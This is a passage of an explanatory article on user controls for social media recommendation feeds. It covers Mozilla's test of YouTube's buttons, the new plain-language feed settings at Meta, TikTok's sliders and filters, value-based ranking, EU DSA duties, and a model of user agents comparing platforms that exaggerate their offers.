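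Now suppose 15 of the modern lovers rate antique chairs 0.9. Even the best description with only one pattern of taste then has an error of about 28.6, which is too high, so the software has to learn both patterns. Everyone sees their favorite style, including the 15, because they still rate modern chairs higher. Nobody is worse off, but the 15 gain nothing, and somebody would have to organize them.

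### YouTube's buttons

Settings could spare people this guesswork if they worked reliably. In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested four of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. The volunteers rejected videos they didn't want, and Mozilla counted how often YouTube later recommended similar ones, using research assistants and software to judge similarity. According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the controls prevented the following shares of unwanted recommendations:

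| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the following months, YouTube recommended dozens more videos in the same style, including some about drinking glow sticks and, eventually, about the grandmother again.

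In a statement that 9to5Google reprinted in part, YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work. The first objection has some merit, because a button for blocking a channel can't be expected to stop similar videos from other channels, which Mozilla counted as failures. It is a weaker defense of "not interested", which prevented only one in nine unwanted recommendations. A person pressing that button may be rejecting a video, a channel or a subject, and the button doesn't record which.

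Tubefilter (2022) also raised concerns that people who install such an extension may not be typical and that Firefox competes with Google's browser. Random assignment still makes the comparison between controls fairly trustworthy, although the percentages could differ among ordinary users. Mozilla summarized its survey less carefully, concluding that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that only 39.3% of respondents had noticed no change, while 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped and 23% had a mixed experience, often because the videos went away and then came back.

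Becca Ricks, who co-wrote the Mozilla report, told Engadget that platforms could ask people what they want as well as tracking their behavior. Several platforms have since started asking.

### Telling the feed in words

Instagram introduced a page called "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. It shows an AI-written summary of a user's likely interests, and the user can add topics or ask for more or less of them. These choices at first affected only short videos, but since June 2026 the same choices have applied across the app. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes labels, such as "From Running", on posts recommended because of a listed interest. The labels help users work out why a post appeared, which the YouTube volunteers had trouble doing.

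TikTok has sliders that adjust how often users see about a dozen broad topics, such as travel and sports. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) says the sliders won't eliminate any topic entirely. TikTok's keyword filters are stricter. They restrict videos containing the words a user lists, and a newer version uses AI to add synonyms. A user who never wants to see a subject therefore has to describe it in keywords.

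Facebook went further on October 13, 2026, when it began letting people type what they want into a chatbot. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that the feature covers the main feed and short videos, and that recommendations respond immediately. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. Their answer could show whether they object to the video, its maker or the subject.

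These controls also last for different lengths of time. A request on Threads, another Meta app, lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta didn't explain how much a request counts or what happens if two conflict. Facebook users can stop suggested posts for 30 days, according to Meta's list of settings, *User Control*. Meta describes its "Not interested" button only as feedback that its systems take into account.

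### When an instruction and later behavior conflict

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, news recommender researcher Christoph Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything they can find about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The friend's results are reassuring, but the illness may keep appearing in the reader's feed. The reader can now tell Facebook that they no longer want to see it. Trattner asks what happens to that instruction if they later read another article on the subject. Meta has said that it combines instructions with its existing signals, so the instruction may gradually have less effect.

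For example, suppose a system estimates a person's interest in disaster videos from the share they watch to the end, and they have finished 30 out of 50, or 60%. The person asks for fewer, and the system counts the request as 50 more skipped videos, so the estimate drops to 30%. Then a flood dominates the news, and they finish 60 of the next 100 disaster videos they see. The estimate rises to 45%, and it will keep climbing toward 60% if they go on watching at that rate. The request has lost much of its effect, although the person never withdrew it.

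If the system treated the request as a rule, it would stop suggesting disaster videos no matter how many the person watched elsewhere. This would protect people from their own impulses, but the rule could remain in force after they stopped wanting it. Someone who blocked football two years ago and now searches for every match has probably changed their mind.

Trattner would let users choose the kind of instruction they give. A removal or pause would last for a stated period unless they deliberately changed it, while a softer "show less" could adapt to their behavior. Users could also keep the accounts they follow while getting fewer unrequested posts on the same subject. For example, a reader might want the local newspaper's reports on a flood without many other disaster videos. The app would explain how it had interpreted a request, since software that sorts posts into topics makes mistakes.

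A complete reset doesn't solve this problem. Instagram lets people clear their recommendations, but it then starts learning again from what they do. If impulsive clicks produced the old profile, they will probably produce a similar one.

The companies' announcements contain little evidence that the new settings work. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns early, whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than it otherwise would have, and whether people understand what replaces it. Mozilla's method would suit the first two checks if the researchers recorded exactly what each person asked for.

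It is also hard to tell how many people use the settings. TikTok wrote in 2025 that its keyword filters had filtered over 200 million words from feeds. It didn't report how many people had set up filters, and a few popular keywords could account for much of the total. Trattner points out that better controls don't help people who never open them and still depend on the default feed.

### Ranking by values people choose

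Most of these settings deal with topics, but people may care more about how a post treats its topic. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users rank their feeds by the values posts express. It uses the same 19 values as the audit that found X's ranking slightly at odds with its users' values. A language model identifies the values in each post, the user decides how much each value should count for or against a post, and the system reorders the feed by the resulting scores.

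Such a system can follow someone's instructions exactly without the person being able to see any difference in their feed. To test for this, the researchers showed people two rankings of their own X feeds, one based on values and one by X's algorithm, without saying which was which. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the values came from a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people set the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Participants in both experiments could tell the two rankings apart, but the difficulty increased as they adjusted more values at once and then leveled off.

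Combinations are probably harder to recognize because they leave the top of the feed without an obvious theme. If someone asks only for more caring, posts about helping neighbors rise to the top. If they also ask for more achievement, a post about a promotion may score as high as one about a food bank. With nineteen sliders, people can adjust the feed in more ways than they can easily check.

Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between the new rankings and X's was 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of all pairs of posts, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. The low agreement is evidence that X's ranking doesn't already do what these users asked for, but it doesn't show that the new feeds were better, because shuffling the posts would also give a figure near zero.

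People often chose settings that matched their answers to a values questionnaire, so the controls probably captured something stable about them. But people may recognize a feed that reflects their values without wanting to read it every day. A longer trial could measure how often people went back to X's own ranking and whether they were glad they had.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes the strongest legal duties to offer users a choice. The table, based on Trattner's account, separates what already binds companies from what does not.

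| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Binding on the platforms it covers | An explanation of the main factors in the ranking and how users can influence them, and direct access to any choice between rankings |
| DSA, Article 38 | Binding on very large platforms and search engines | At least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling |
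| Guidelines on protecting minors (2025) | Voluntary | Complete and permanent resets, and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects |
| Digital Fairness Act | In preparation | Possibly limits on unfair personalization |
| Australian off switch | Proposal | A way to turn the algorithm off |

Profiling here means using personal data to predict what someone will like. Neither article gives people a general right to a reset or requires a platform to follow a typed instruction. A company could therefore meet both duties while letting the effect of a "not interested" click fade after a week, if it explained its ranking properly.

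The guidelines on minors come closest to addressing this, because they recommend that feedback have lasting effects. They are voluntary, but the European Commission considers them when judging whether a platform has met its binding duty to protect children, so a platform that ignores them takes some risk. Trattner would like to extend the same principle to adults and sees the Digital Fairness Act as an opportunity to do so.

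A right to choose another feed does little for users if the choice is hard to find or doesn't last. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* reports that most very large platforms have added an option without profiling, as Article 38 requires, but have made it hard to reach or "non-sticky", meaning people have to keep choosing it. It calls for the Commission to enforce Article 27's rule on direct access. Meta lists a chronological feed among its controls, but the list doesn't show how many taps it takes to reach the feed or whether the setting survives closing the app.

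Where switching is easy, a sizable minority of people may do it. Nearly a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had already switched, but they were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among all users could be quite different.

### The trouble with an off switch

Australia's proposed off switch would resemble the choice in Article 38. Trattner agrees with earlier critics in Tech Policy Press that an on-off choice isn't enough. Turning an algorithm off discards its correct guesses along with its mistakes, whereas the person whose friend had the medical tests wants to remove one mistaken interest. People also can't judge the replacement feed without knowing how it selects posts, for example whether it shows the newest, the most popular or a mixture.

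The Twitter audit and the Alibaba experiment suggest that turning off the algorithm would barely change how satisfied people are with some feeds and would make others much less useful. People would also still be following the accounts they found through the algorithm.

An off switch for personalized ranking has an advantage over a typed instruction because anyone can check whether it works. Users can see whether posts appear in chronological order, but not whether the platform still applies their request for fewer disaster videos. The switch also gives an option to people who don't trust the company to infer anything about them.

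DSA Observatory wants the Commission to go further and encourage platforms to let people choose a recommender from another company. Some smaller networks already work this way. On Bluesky, for example, users can subscribe to feeds that run on different algorithms. *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) reports that Princeton researchers have built a tool that lets people make their own feeds from scratch and are studying the effects. Being able to choose would let people leave a bad recommender without leaving their friends, which would weaken the lock-in that lets a platform with a worse algorithm keep its users.

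### An agent that compares platforms

A user could also have their own software compare what several platforms offer. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model a "user agent" that asks each platform for its best suggestion and picks one. This widens the choice, but it also gives every platform a reason to exaggerate. If a product is really worth $r$ to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform can describe it as worth

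$$A = r + \lambda(1-r),$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 for an honest description and 1 for the highest possible claim.

Suppose three shops offer guitars worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a user, and each claims that its guitar is worth 1. The agent can't tell them apart, so it picks at random and the user gets 0.6 on average. Someone who had always bought from the best shop is worse off with the agent. Zheng and colleagues prove that this outcome can persist, because a shop that claimed less than its rivals would only lose customers.

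The agent can protect the user by correcting for each shop's past exaggeration. If it buys the guitar worth 0.3, which the shop claimed was worth 1, it subtracts 0.7 from that shop's next claim. Once it has bought from all three shops, its corrected scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, even though every shop still claims 1. This works as long as each shop exaggerates by about the same amount each time.

Learning this takes purchases, and some of them will be bad. If the agent updates its record fully after each purchase, Zheng and colleagues' main result implies that the user's average benefit from leaving their original platform is at least

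$$G - \frac{n}{T} - \frac{\delta}{2\nu}.$$

Here $G$ is what the user would gain if every description were accurate, $n$ is the number of platforms, and $T$ is the number of choices the agent makes. $\delta$ is the most that any platform's overstatement varies, and $\nu$ measures how random the agent's choices are.

With 10 platforms, a possible gain of 0.1 and steady exaggeration, the user is guaranteed to come out at least even after 100 choices, which is a small number for songs but a large one for guitars. If $\nu$ is 0.1 and the exaggeration varies by 0.01, the number doubles to 200. If the exaggeration varies by 0.02, the formula gives no guarantee. But the guarantee is very conservative. In one simulation, users were measurably better off after 128 choices, while the theory guaranteed this only after 1,465.

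Adding bad platforms can leave a user worse off even when a perfect one joins at the same time. Suppose the user's old platform is worth 0.5, a new one is worth 1, and 30 others are worth 0, and all of them claim the maximum value. Over the first 16 choices, the agent averages less than 0.1 because it keeps trying platforms it knows nothing about, while staying with the old platform would have averaged 0.5.

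Zheng and colleagues also simulated 128 users and 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. Without a record of past exaggeration, users did worse on average than on their original platforms. With a record, they did worse on average after 64 choices but better by 0.048 after 4,096, although about a third of them still did worse.

A second simulation divided 2,048 musical instruments and accessories from Amazon's catalog among invented shops, and the agent didn't clearly help. With 16 shops, the best product available was only 0.039 better than the one at the user's original shop. Randomness in the agent's choices reduced the benefit by 0.046, so users would have been slightly worse off even if every description had been true. An agent can do little for people whose usual shop is already nearly as good as the others.

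The model also assumes that the agent learns exactly what each purchase was worth to the user. A real agent would have to infer this from what the user says or does afterward, so it would face the same inversion problem as the platforms. The Amazon simulation measured value by how closely a product's description matched a user's past purchases. In the groups the researchers checked, this measure had a weak or even negative relationship with the ratings people gave. And if a platform used its information advantage to sell glossy face creams, and the user never discovered that the creams did nothing, the agent could not learn to distrust the platform.
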